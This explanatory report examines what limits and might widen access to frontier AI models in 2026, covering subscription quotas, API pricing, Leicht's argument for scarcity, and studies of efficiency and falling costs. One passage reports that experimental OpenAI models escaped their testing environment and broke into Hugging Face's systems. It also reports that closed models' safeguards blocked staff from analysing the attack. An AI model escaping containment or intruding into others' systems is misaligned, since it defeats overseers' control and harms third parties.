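# What could widen access to frontier AI: efficiency, competition, open models, new chips, regulation and substitution

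## What is effective access to frontier AI, and what limits it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given date. At the end of 2026, frontier models include Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, but most of them get a smaller model or limited use of the best one. Anthropic offers one version of its strongest model only to organisations it has vetted. Having access to AI therefore doesn't mean being able to use the best models in useful amounts. Six forces could widen access to them: more efficient algorithms, competition between providers, models that anyone can download, new chips, government action, and the replacement of the frontier model with something cheaper. How much each could help depends on what "access" means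 and what limits it.

### Why one more user costs something

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces of text, often part of a word. Providers bill by the token. A model's weights, a very large set of numbers, determine which tokens it produces from a given text. Developers set the weights through training, adjusting them repeatedly until the output improves. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests.

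The developer of a closed model, or a partner, keeps the weights on computers it controls, and people can use the model only through a service. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, subject to its licence. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan likens the difference to renting and owning. Kostanyan has a stake in the matter as an employee of Reflection, which builds open-weight models. The comparison is fair, but someone who downloads a model still has to pay for the computers that run it.

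This running cost sets AI apart from ordinary software. Another copy of a word processor runs on the buyer's own computer and costs the seller almost nothing. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token requires more computation on expensive chips. Providers lower the cost of each answer by serving many users at once on the same chips, but they can't eliminate it. *Cut Off*, a May 2026 essay by the policy writer Anton Leicht, calls access to a frontier model "a zero-sum game". That is about right in any given week but too strong over several years, because companies can build more data centres, as Leicht wants them to.

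The programmer Simon Willison tests new models by asking each to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) reports what the drawings cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at the "high" effort setting and 88.71 cents at the maximum, where the model does far more work before it finishes. The list price is $40 per million output tokens, so the more expensive drawing took roughly 22,000 tokens. Drawings by GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, cost between 2.41 and 13.69 cents. These amounts are small for one picture, but they add up quickly for an agent, a model that works through a long task in many steps with little supervision.

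### Five conditions

A user has effective access to a model when five conditions hold together:

1. Permission: the developer, and any government with a say, let the user apply the model to the task in hand.
2. Price: the user can pay for the amount of work the task needs.
3. Quantity: the provider actually serves that amount, at a usable speed.
4. Ability to use: the user has the skills, equipment and organisation to turn the output into finished work.
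5. Continuity: the user can reasonably expect the other four to last.

Having an account does not guarantee permission to use a model for every task or to use every product. In July 2026, by Kostanyan's account, experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work, because analysing an attack looks much like preparing one. The staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. OpenAI has said that the stricter safeguards on GPT-6.2 may constrain some security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Access also depends on where users live. In September OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run continuously, but not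 for individual Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*.

A user can meet four of the conditions and still lack access. For example, a freelance programmer who subscribed to ChatGPT Plus, an inexpensive paid plan, in September 2026 had permission to use GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. She could afford the fee, she knew how to direct a coding agent, and her subscription renewed each month. But according to Begeek's *Le piège de GPT-6 Astra se cache dans vos quotas* (2026), Plus allowed about 5 to 45 Astra messages from her own machine before she hit the limit, and complex tasks used up the allowance faster. On a large project she would spend much of her time waiting or working with a weaker model. If her account is eligible, OpenAI will sell her credits to continue, so her use then depends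 on what she can afford, but it doesn't sell credits for some models and features.

The ability to use frontier AI is harder to measure. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers, influential countries without a leading AI developer, can compete in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. That takes years of reorganisation, and buying access to the models doesn't replace it.

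### Who gets what at the end of 2026

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Earlier in the year, CTV News reported that the company had passed one billion active users and two million businesses. Far fewer people pay. When ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, OpenAI counted just over 50 million subscribers, about one user in eighteen. Constantin also reports that over 35 million people a week build things with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, its counterpart for office tasks. That is around 3% of weekly users, and it matters because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to subscribers in these products. Not all of the other 97% are shut out, since many of them only want a quick answer, which a small model can give.

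OpenAI lifted the cap on text chats for free ChatGPT users in August 2026 (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers*, 2026). File uploads, images, voice and in-depth research each have their own limits, which free users reach quickly, according to Medina's *ChatGPT gratis* (2026). In September, the consultant Jeroen Vonk compared ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. His *Which AI assistant?* (2026) reports that free users mostly get each company's small, fast model and only limited use of the heavier one. ChatGPT took in about 12 pages of text at a time on the free plan, 40 on paid plans and 250 on the most expensive plan.

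Subscription prices rise steeply from there. Medina found that in Mexico, ChatGPT's Go plan costs 110 pesos a month, Plus costs 399, and Pro starts at 1,700. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists Pro at $100, $200 and $500. According to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* by 赛博禅心 (2026), the $500 plan includes 25 times the usage of Plus and a speed setting that runs GPT-6 Astra up to eight times faster.

All these plans have a fixed price, but the provider decides how much usage it buys. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* (2024) says that the $200 plan launched in December 2024 included unlimited use of o1, then the company's smartest model. Since 30 October 2026, the same $200 has bought half as much Work and Codex usage as it did the day before. The two offers are not strictly comparable, because people in 2024 were mostly chatting and agents use far more computing power. OpenAI attributes the cut to its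 "increasingly efficient models", and if a task now takes half the computing power, subscribers may have lost nothing. Barlow (2026), in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, reported that OpenAI admitted in late November to a billing mistake in the launch of GPT-6.2, and that the correction means paying users can reach their limits up to 40% faster. One Plus subscriber, quoted in TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*, had used a quarter of an allowance in seven minutes.

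With metered use, the customer's software sends requests straight to the provider through an application programming interface (API), and the customer pays for each token. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while Sol costs $2 and $10, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic charges the same $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2, and twice that for a mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times faster. For a company with money, metered use is usually the most reliable way to get a large number of tokens.

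Some models on the list require permission as well as money, though. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model at the same price. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and is available to all users. Organisations must apply for Mythos, and Anthropic checks them before granting access.

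### Last year's best and today's best

So far, "access" has meant access to whatever model a user wants, which can be either of two kinds. Fixed-level access is access to a stated level of capability, such as that of the best model from a year ago. Frontier access is access to the current best model, so what it requires changes whenever a better one is released.

For routine work, the fixed level is what counts. A firm that uses AI to sort invoices needs a model that does so reliably. Once it has one, the release of a stronger model doesn't leave the firm worse off. OpenAI uses this distinction in its product line. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work.

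When users compete, however, last year's model may no longer be good enough, even though it works as well as before, because a competitor's model may find a better drug candidate or write better software. Computer security is the clearest case, since a defender whose model finds nine flaws in a system is still vulnerable if the attacker's model finds a tenth. Leicht makes a similar distinction in another essay, *Import Imperatives*, between a country's reasons to want capable AI in itself and its reasons to avoid falling behind others, and he admits that both are uncertain.

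How much of the economy falls on each side is in dispute. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) accepts that some military uses may need an edge over an adversary, but argues that models near the frontier are good enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, from manufacturing to healthcare. The think tank ORF Middle East similarly wrote that Chinese open-weight models had become sufficient for most business workloads at a fraction of the American price. Both claims are plausible for the tasks firms give AI today, but they are weaker as forecasts, because firms find new uses for stronger models and some of those uses will be competitive.

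### Leicht's argument that access will narrow

*Cut Off* appeared on 13 May 2026 in Leicht's newsletter, *Threading the Needle*. The month before, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with considerable ability to find and patch software flaws, and had offered it only to a few companies. OpenAI then limited the release of a model that was reportedly similar. Leicht expects such restrictions to persist and access to frontier AI to become scarce and selective, for three reasons.

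Leicht's argument from computing power starts with the cost of serving each user. Developers are already short of chips (Anthropic was looking for spare capacity, even at its rival xAI), and AI that could match human workers would use far more tokens. Leicht accepts that efficiency will make existing capabilities cheaper, and that a year on, the abilities of Mythos might be very cheap. But he says such savings "don't mean that Mythos 2 will be cheaper than Mythos", and that the frontier has been getting more expensive for years. Each new customer therefore takes up scarce computing power as well as bringing in revenue. This means a large country cannot rely on the size of its market to secure supply, as it could when it bought software from Microsoft. Leicht expects buyers to compete for tokens, and the winners to be those who can earn the most from them, or American firms if Washington gives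 them priority.

Security concerns also limit access. A developer with a dangerous model will release it first to defenders, then to customers it trusts, and to everyone perhaps only when the model is no longer the best. Developers also fear distillation, the training of a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Leicht estimates that companies such as China's DeepSeek are six to nine months behind the frontier and attributes part of their success to distillation. If a rival can copy a model within six months, the developer has six months to earn back the cost of research, which gives it good reason to check users' identities and restrict use.

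Leicht expects that once the US government has a formal role in deciding who receives new models, it will use that role for other purposes, as it already links trade talks to intelligence sharing. A country could do everything right on security and still lose access over an unrelated dispute.

Leicht expects a new model to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to firms that have passed strict checks. The general public would get it some months later, inside limited products and with too few tokens to use it well. Unlimited access would come only after the next generation had begun the same staged release. Leicht does not welcome this. One of his proposed remedies is for countries to build data centres in return for guaranteed access, an idea he also set out in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

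The three reasons support one another. A developer whose chips are fully booked loses little by turning a foreign customer away, so scarcity makes it easier to be cautious. Leicht acknowledges that the argument matters only to those who need the best AI, not just good AI. By the time he wrote *The Moonshot*, he had become more confident that the frontier is that important and that American supply is that volatile.

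The opposing view, which Leicht calls a common mantra, is that tokens will soon be abundant. On this view, market pressure and heavy investment will increase supply and lower prices, and whoever uses tokens best will come out ahead. WiredGov and ORF Middle East argue a related point, that most users can do without the best model, so its tokens don't need to be plentiful.

Events since May support both sides. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Anthropic's earlier Fable and Mythos models were withdrawn for a time because of US government directives, which was a clear failure of continuity. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both cost a fifth less per token than the models they replaced, and Anthropic sells Fable to everyone. Lower token prices don't always make the best answers cheaper, however. Willison's test drawing of a pelican cost less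 with the new Astra than with the old one at the "high" setting, but at maximum effort it cost 88.71 cents, up from 63.21. These are single drawings, too few to support a forecast, but they show how the price per token can fall while the price of the best available answer rises.

Three questions help in judging any force that might widen access. The first is which of the five conditions it changes. A cheaper chip, for example, lowers the price of an answer but doesn't help a security researcher when safeguards block their requests. The second is whether it widens access to the frontier or only to a fixed level of capability. The third is what it depends on, such as spare chips, a rival willing to cut its prices, or a developer that keeps publishing its weights.

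## How do efficiency gains make a given capability cheaper?

Developers can save computation when they train a model and when they run it. Training efficiency improves when it takes fewer arithmetic operations to build a model with a given level of capability. Inference efficiency improves when each answer takes fewer operations or when the chips spend less time idle.

More efficient inference directly improves two of the five conditions of access, price and quantity, because the same chips can produce more answers. Training efficiency has a less direct effect. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every answer the model gives. If training costs $100 million and the model writes a quadrillion tokens, training adds ten cents to the cost of each million tokens, so even a tenfold saving would cut the price by only nine cents. But cheaper training would let more organisations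 afford to build such a model, which may lower prices and give customers an alternative if one supplier cuts them off.

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) presents two rates of progress that are easy to confuse. Hernandez and Brown found that the efficiency of training an image classifier to a fixed standard doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The AI Index 2025 reported that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. The first figure measures training and the second measures use, and they concern different kinds of model, so the much faster second rate doesn't show that progress sped up.

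### Using the chips more fully

The number of parameters a model uses for each token is the most important influence on the cost of serving it, according to Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues in *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* Parameters are the numbers that make up the model's weights. The processors have to load each parameter the model uses from memory and compute with it. The cost of an answer is therefore roughly the number of tokens in it, times the parameters used per token, times the cost of using one parameter once.

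Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token and stores each in 16 bits, or two bytes. The weights then fill 200 gigabytes. If the computer's memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second, the processors can read all the weights 20 times a second, so a single user gets 20 tokens a second. If the computer rents for $10 an hour, a million tokens cost about $139. That is more than three times what OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra's output, so nobody could sell a model this way.

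The processors in this example spend most of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Batching uses each set of weights on many users' tokens before fetching the next set. With 50 users in the batch, the same computer produces 1,000 tokens a second, and a million tokens cost less than $3. Batch size is limited by how much arithmetic the processors can do and by memory, because each conversation takes up memory of its own. A provider also needs enough users at once to fill the batch.

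Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 shrinks the hypothetical model from 200 gigabytes to 50, so it fits on fewer chips, and the processors can read through it 80 times a second instead of 20. But four bits can represent only 16 distinct values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, so most weights are rounded slightly, and too much rounding makes the model's answers worse.

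Providers also avoid repeating work. To choose the next token, a model uses intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation. If it recomputed them each time, writing a 500-token answer about a 10,000-token contract would mean processing about 5.1 million tokens. Storing the results in memory, in a key-value cache, reduces that to about 10,500. Providers can also reuse the cache across requests, so the model can answer a hundred questions about the same contract after processing the contract only once. But caches take up memory, which limits the size of a batch, so much recent work goes into making them smaller or packing them more tightly.

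Finally, a small model can draft text for a large one to check, a method known as speculative decoding. The small model might propose four tokens. The large model checks all four in one pass through its weights, which takes little longer than producing a single token. It keeps the tokens before the first mistake and supplies the next one itself. If it keeps three on average, each pass yields four tokens instead of one, though the time the small model takes offsets some of the gain. With the right rule for accepting proposals, the text is as good as the large model's own. The gain is largest when the processors would otherwise be waiting for data from memory. It shrinks in a full batch, where the computation spent on rejected tokens could have served other users.

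These engineering gains have a limit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, points out that chips can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a weight can't take up less than one bit. It roughly guesses that such optimisation might make a crude early implementation 20 times more efficient, and one that engineers have already spent many months on perhaps 3 times. The reasoning seems sound, but the numbers are guesses by someone who admits to having no experience of training language models. For costs to keep falling for years on the same hardware, the model has to get smaller or its answers shorter.

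### Smaller models and shorter answers

A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token. Its designers divide much of the network into blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. If 10 of the invented model's 100 billion parameters take part in each token, the arithmetic falls from about 200 billion operations to 20 billion. All 100 billion parameters still have to sit in memory, since the next token may need different experts. The model will also usually be weaker than one that uses all its parameters for every token, so the gain at equal quality is less than tenfold. For training, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an efficiency gain of 2 times, taken from earlier research. The sceptical essay gives a figure of perhaps 3 times for the more refined version in DeepSeek-V3,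 an open-weight Chinese model.

Distillation goes further by replacing the large model with a smaller one. Developers have a strong model, the teacher, answer many questions, then train a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the answers and often the reasoning behind them. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the computation used to train BERT, according to Anson Ho's February 2026 guide to software progress for the research group Epoch AI.

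In distillation, student models improve whenever their teacher models do. That is why the sceptical essay attributes most of the fall in inference costs at a given quality to distillation, despite its doubts about other gains. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that overall inference efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, after trying to remove the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, but they call the figure uncertain.

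Distillation may not be able to continue at this rate. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests that below some size a model is probably too small for general agent work, however good the model it learns from. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the apparent saving may disappear in real use. Buyers therefore have reason to test a distilled model on the actual task before assuming that it matches the larger one.

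The remaining way to save money is to reach the same answer in fewer tokens. Reasoning models write out long working before they reply, and customers pay for those tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this added cost will last. He thinks reinforcement learning, which trains these models by trial and reward, helps mainly by teaching them to make use of longer outputs, and that developers cannot spread the cost of those outputs across users as they can with the cost of training.

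Epoch replies that the burden is real at first but fades for any fixed level of capability. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at its high reasoning setting to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at its low setting with about 5 million. Token use fell more than eightfold in those eight months, but the cost fell only about threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year, because each GPT-5.2 token cost more. The score is rough because Epoch later found errors in many of the problems (*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*), though both results predate the corrections. One pair of models on one benchmark can't establish a trend, but the comparison shows why token counts alone are a poor measure of savings.

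### How researchers estimate catch-up progress

Smaller models can match older, larger ones because training has improved. Catch-up progress measures this improvement as the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to match an earlier model's capability.

The usual way to measure catch-up progress uses each model's release date, its score on some measure of capability and an estimate of its training computation. The researcher picks a score and finds the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less computation than any before. A line through these record-holders gives the rate of progress. If the record fell from 10^24 operations one January to 10^23 the next, catch-up progress at that score was tenfold in a year. The researcher repeats this for other scores and combines the results.

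MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies the method to models from 2023 to 2025. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.) The scores come from the tester Artificial Analysis, whose index averaged ten benchmarks, and the computation figures come from Epoch. The paper estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability fell about 60-fold a year, using a weighted mean across capability levels, or 16-fold using the median. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

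The interval is wide because only a handful of models defines the trend line at each capability level, so one unusual model can tilt it. Rates at individual levels ranged from about 2 times to about 30,000 times a year. At one level, xAI's Grok 3 set the starting point with an enormous amount of computation, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less. That drop was too large to reflect a week of progress. After a critic objected to the inclusion of Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the author reran the analysis without them. The mean fell to 44 times a year while the median stayed at 16, so the median is safer to quote.

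As a check, the author compared two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the computation to train and scored higher. But it was more expensive to use, because it cost about the same per token and wrote many more tokens per answer.

For some years the standard figure for progress in training efficiency was much lower, about 3 times a year. It came from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023. The study looked only at pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and judged models by how well they predicted it. MIRI's figures are based on the benchmark scores of finished models, which also reflect later training in following instructions and reasoning, and any effort to do well on the benchmarks themselves. The comparison used reasoning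 models at their highest effort settings, so part of the apparent saving in training is offset by the extra computation needed for each answer. The method also looks for the model trained with the least computation at each level of capability, so it tends to pick models whose computation has been underestimated.

The size of the gain also depends on whether one looks at the typical model or the one that needed the least computation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, excluding reasoning models. Improvements shared across the field cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. In the same data, the least computation any major developer used to reach one low score fell by a factor of 50, or by a factor of nearly 8,000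 when small developers are included.

Other estimates fall between the extremes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale before measuring efficiency, and Ho's guide for Epoch AI gives a personal guess that covers all stages of training.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in training computation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
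| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6 times | 2 to 50 (95%) |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| MIRI | Finished models, 2023–2025 | 16 times (median), 60 times (mean) | 2 to 200 (80%), around an expected 20 |

Policy papers cite different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, from a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives 3 to 60. The disagreement had not narrowed by October, when Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI research could accelerate itself. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differed by a factor of ten, more than estimates of any other input to the model. On this evidence, a rate of several times a year is likely for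 recent models, but planning around a precise number is risky.

### What counts as algorithmic progress

Researchers have traditionally called all of these efficiency gains "algorithmic progress", which implies that they came from better designs and training methods. Their actual source matters for access, because a newcomer with little computing power can copy a published method but may not be able to copy whatever else produced the gains.

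Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. They removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, but the improvements together delivered only 7.9 times because they overlapped. Both totals are far below the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023.

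Much of the missing gain appeared when the researchers varied the scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and carries forward a running summary. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets, its advantage would be about 352 times. Developers also corrected the balance between model size and training text in 2022, which contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else the researchers counted contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360 times (6,930 in an earlier version of the paper), or 2.1 times a year. At very small budgets, they estimate the whole decade's progress at perhaps 20 times, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period.

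Much measured progress may have come from using more computation on the transformer, a design that dates from 2017. If so, the yearly rate of improvement depends on the design used as the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at 2 times. Someone who trains a small model today already uses a transformer and can't gain from the switch again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) formally models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computation to exploit them, so capability stalls once computation stops growing.

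The weak point is the extrapolation from LSTM experiments that used under 10^17 operations to budgets about a hundred thousand times larger. Over that range, small errors in the slope produce large errors in the result, and the LSTM might have done better with more careful tuning. Ho adds that models improved in the year before the guide appeared without much growth in training computation, which scale alone can't explain.

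Better training data could make a given capability cheaper. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's much older Llama 2, though their designs are almost the same. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to the training text. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 learned from large amounts of specially written mathematics, code and exam-style questions, which are close to what benchmarks test. At the time, Millidge was arguing from experience, and proposed settling the question by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of computation.

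In an experiment of this kind, Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*) trained small models on combinations of publicly known model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The gains again overlapped, so together they cut computation about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give.

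This is good evidence for small models. Patel and Han doubt that it carries over to the largest ones, which have room to absorb mediocre text and may lose more from a smaller collection than they gain from a cleaner one. They also argue that the main value of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't measure. The result is still encouraging for a newcomer who wants to build a small model on public data, because most of the text collections in the experiment were open to anyone, unlike the expert-written material that leading developers now pay for.

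Actual training costs have also fallen. According to figures from the programmer Andrej Karpathy, which the sceptical essay analyses, OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later a program called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The essay tentatively breaks this 600-fold fall into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. Excluding hardware, the cost fell about 100-fold, or by a factor of roughly 1.9 each year. GPT-2 is a very weak model by current standards, so the rate may not hold for more capable ones.

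Distillation further complicates estimates of catch-up progress, because they usually count the computation used to train the student model but not the teacher. DistilBERT's 3% doesn't include the training of BERT. The same omission affects the 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues measured among major developers, because the most compute-efficient model in that comparison was Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and distilling from it.

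MIRI's analysis includes distilled models because its author expects developers to use existing models to help train new ones by default. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes them from its main analysis. A company that may lawfully train on a strong model's outputs can benefit from the lower cost that distillation makes possible. A country or firm cut off from such models would have to find another source of good training material or use more computation, and its costs would fall more slowly than the headline rates suggest.

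## Why does the best model stay expensive while older capability gets cheap?

Efficiency gains widen access only when they lower the price users pay. That price also depends on hardware, competition between sellers and how much a model writes before it answers. Two studies from 2026 measured the price directly, and both found that an existing level of capability gets several times cheaper every year. One also found that the best available result was getting more expensive at a comparable pace.

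### The falling price of a fixed score

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise a study for Epoch AI of the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. For each score, they found the cheapest way to reach it at different dates over three years and tracked how that minimum cost changed.

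On average, the price fell by 47% a quarter. At that rate about 8% of it is left after a year, a 13-fold fall. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. Coarser evidence suggests that prices have been falling at the overall rate since late 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

Their main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI's o3 could reach it for about 30 cents a question. (The example may concern the smaller o3-mini, since the release date they give, 31 January 2025, is that model's.) Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. This fall is far from typical, since a price that falls 13-fold a year drops only about 47-fold in 18 months. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that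 the company cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July 2026, which may explain a good part of the fall. If the $0.0004 reflects that cut, the price had fallen about 145-fold by the day before.

The price of reaching a given score falls fastest when the score is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold a year. If the rate slows evenly on a logarithmic scale, the price falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. Roodman and Bye suggest this may be because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

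Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, approached the question with a regression. They recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive for April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it had used on a benchmark. Then they fitted this equation:

log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

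The logit of a score is ln(score / (1 − score)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where another point is harder to gain. β₁ measures how much more a better score costs at any given time, and β₂ measures how the price of the same score changes over time. If β₂ is −1.67 a year, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

The main results cover only models on the price-performance frontier, so they exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

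| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, all frontier models (90% interval) | Open-weight frontier models only |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 times (2.2 to 9.6) |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 times (1.9 to 11.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7 times (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price per year. The software result rests on only 13 data points, and its interval runs from a price rise of almost half to a 32-fold fall, so it is compatible with no progress. This uncertainty matters because people use agents most heavily for software.

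These rates are lower than Roodman and Bye's, but the two studies cover different dates and benchmarks, and the intervals are wide enough for both to be roughly right. Both studies' rates are near the bottom of the range of 9 to 900 times a year in an earlier analysis by Epoch AI. That analysis tracked the price per token, so it didn't account for the growing number of tokens that newer models use per answer.

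Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate the causes of falling prices. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 1.4 a year. Dividing the open-weight rates of decline by that figure leaves a factor of about 3 for algorithms in a broad sense, including better data and distillation. The ratio of the overall rate to the open-weight rate is a rough measure of competition. It is 1.15 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on AIME, and results this different reveal little about how much competition mattered. The factor of 3 is also uncertain. Across all open-weight models, including those off the frontier, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the uncertainty interval includes the possibility that it rose.

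### The rising price of the best score

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running the record-holding model on each benchmark, which rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The direction is more trustworthy than the rates because there were only seven record-holders on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two benchmarks.

Matching an old score can get cheaper while setting a new record gets more expensive, because a new record usually takes more computation per answer. Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper, but the next record takes a hundred times as much per answer. The new record then costs ten times what the old one originally did, while matching the old one costs a tenth of that original price.

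Raising a model's score by the last few points can take many more output tokens. GPT-6 Astra scores 55 on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' combined score, at its "high" effort setting and 57 at its maximum. The maximum setting uses more than twice as many output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

How much record scores depend on spending varies by benchmark. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark fixed, progress on GPQA Diamond was only about half as fast, but the difference was small on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. On AIME, a mathematics benchmark, a model that cost $0.10 to run through the test scored about as well as a $1.00 model had three months earlier. A small budget therefore limits users much less in some kinds of work than in others.

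A single release can push both prices in opposite directions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared it with the company's two previous leading models on one version of the index:

| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, maximum | 62 | $3.14 |
| Opus 5, maximum | 63 | $2.34 |
| Fable 5.1, one step below maximum | 65 | $2.72 |
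| Fable 5.1, maximum | 66 | $3.76 |

At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 set the record and cost 20% more than Fable 5, mainly because it wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens. At the next-lower effort setting, it beat Fable 5 by three points and cost 13% less.

### Is the frontier still getting more expensive?

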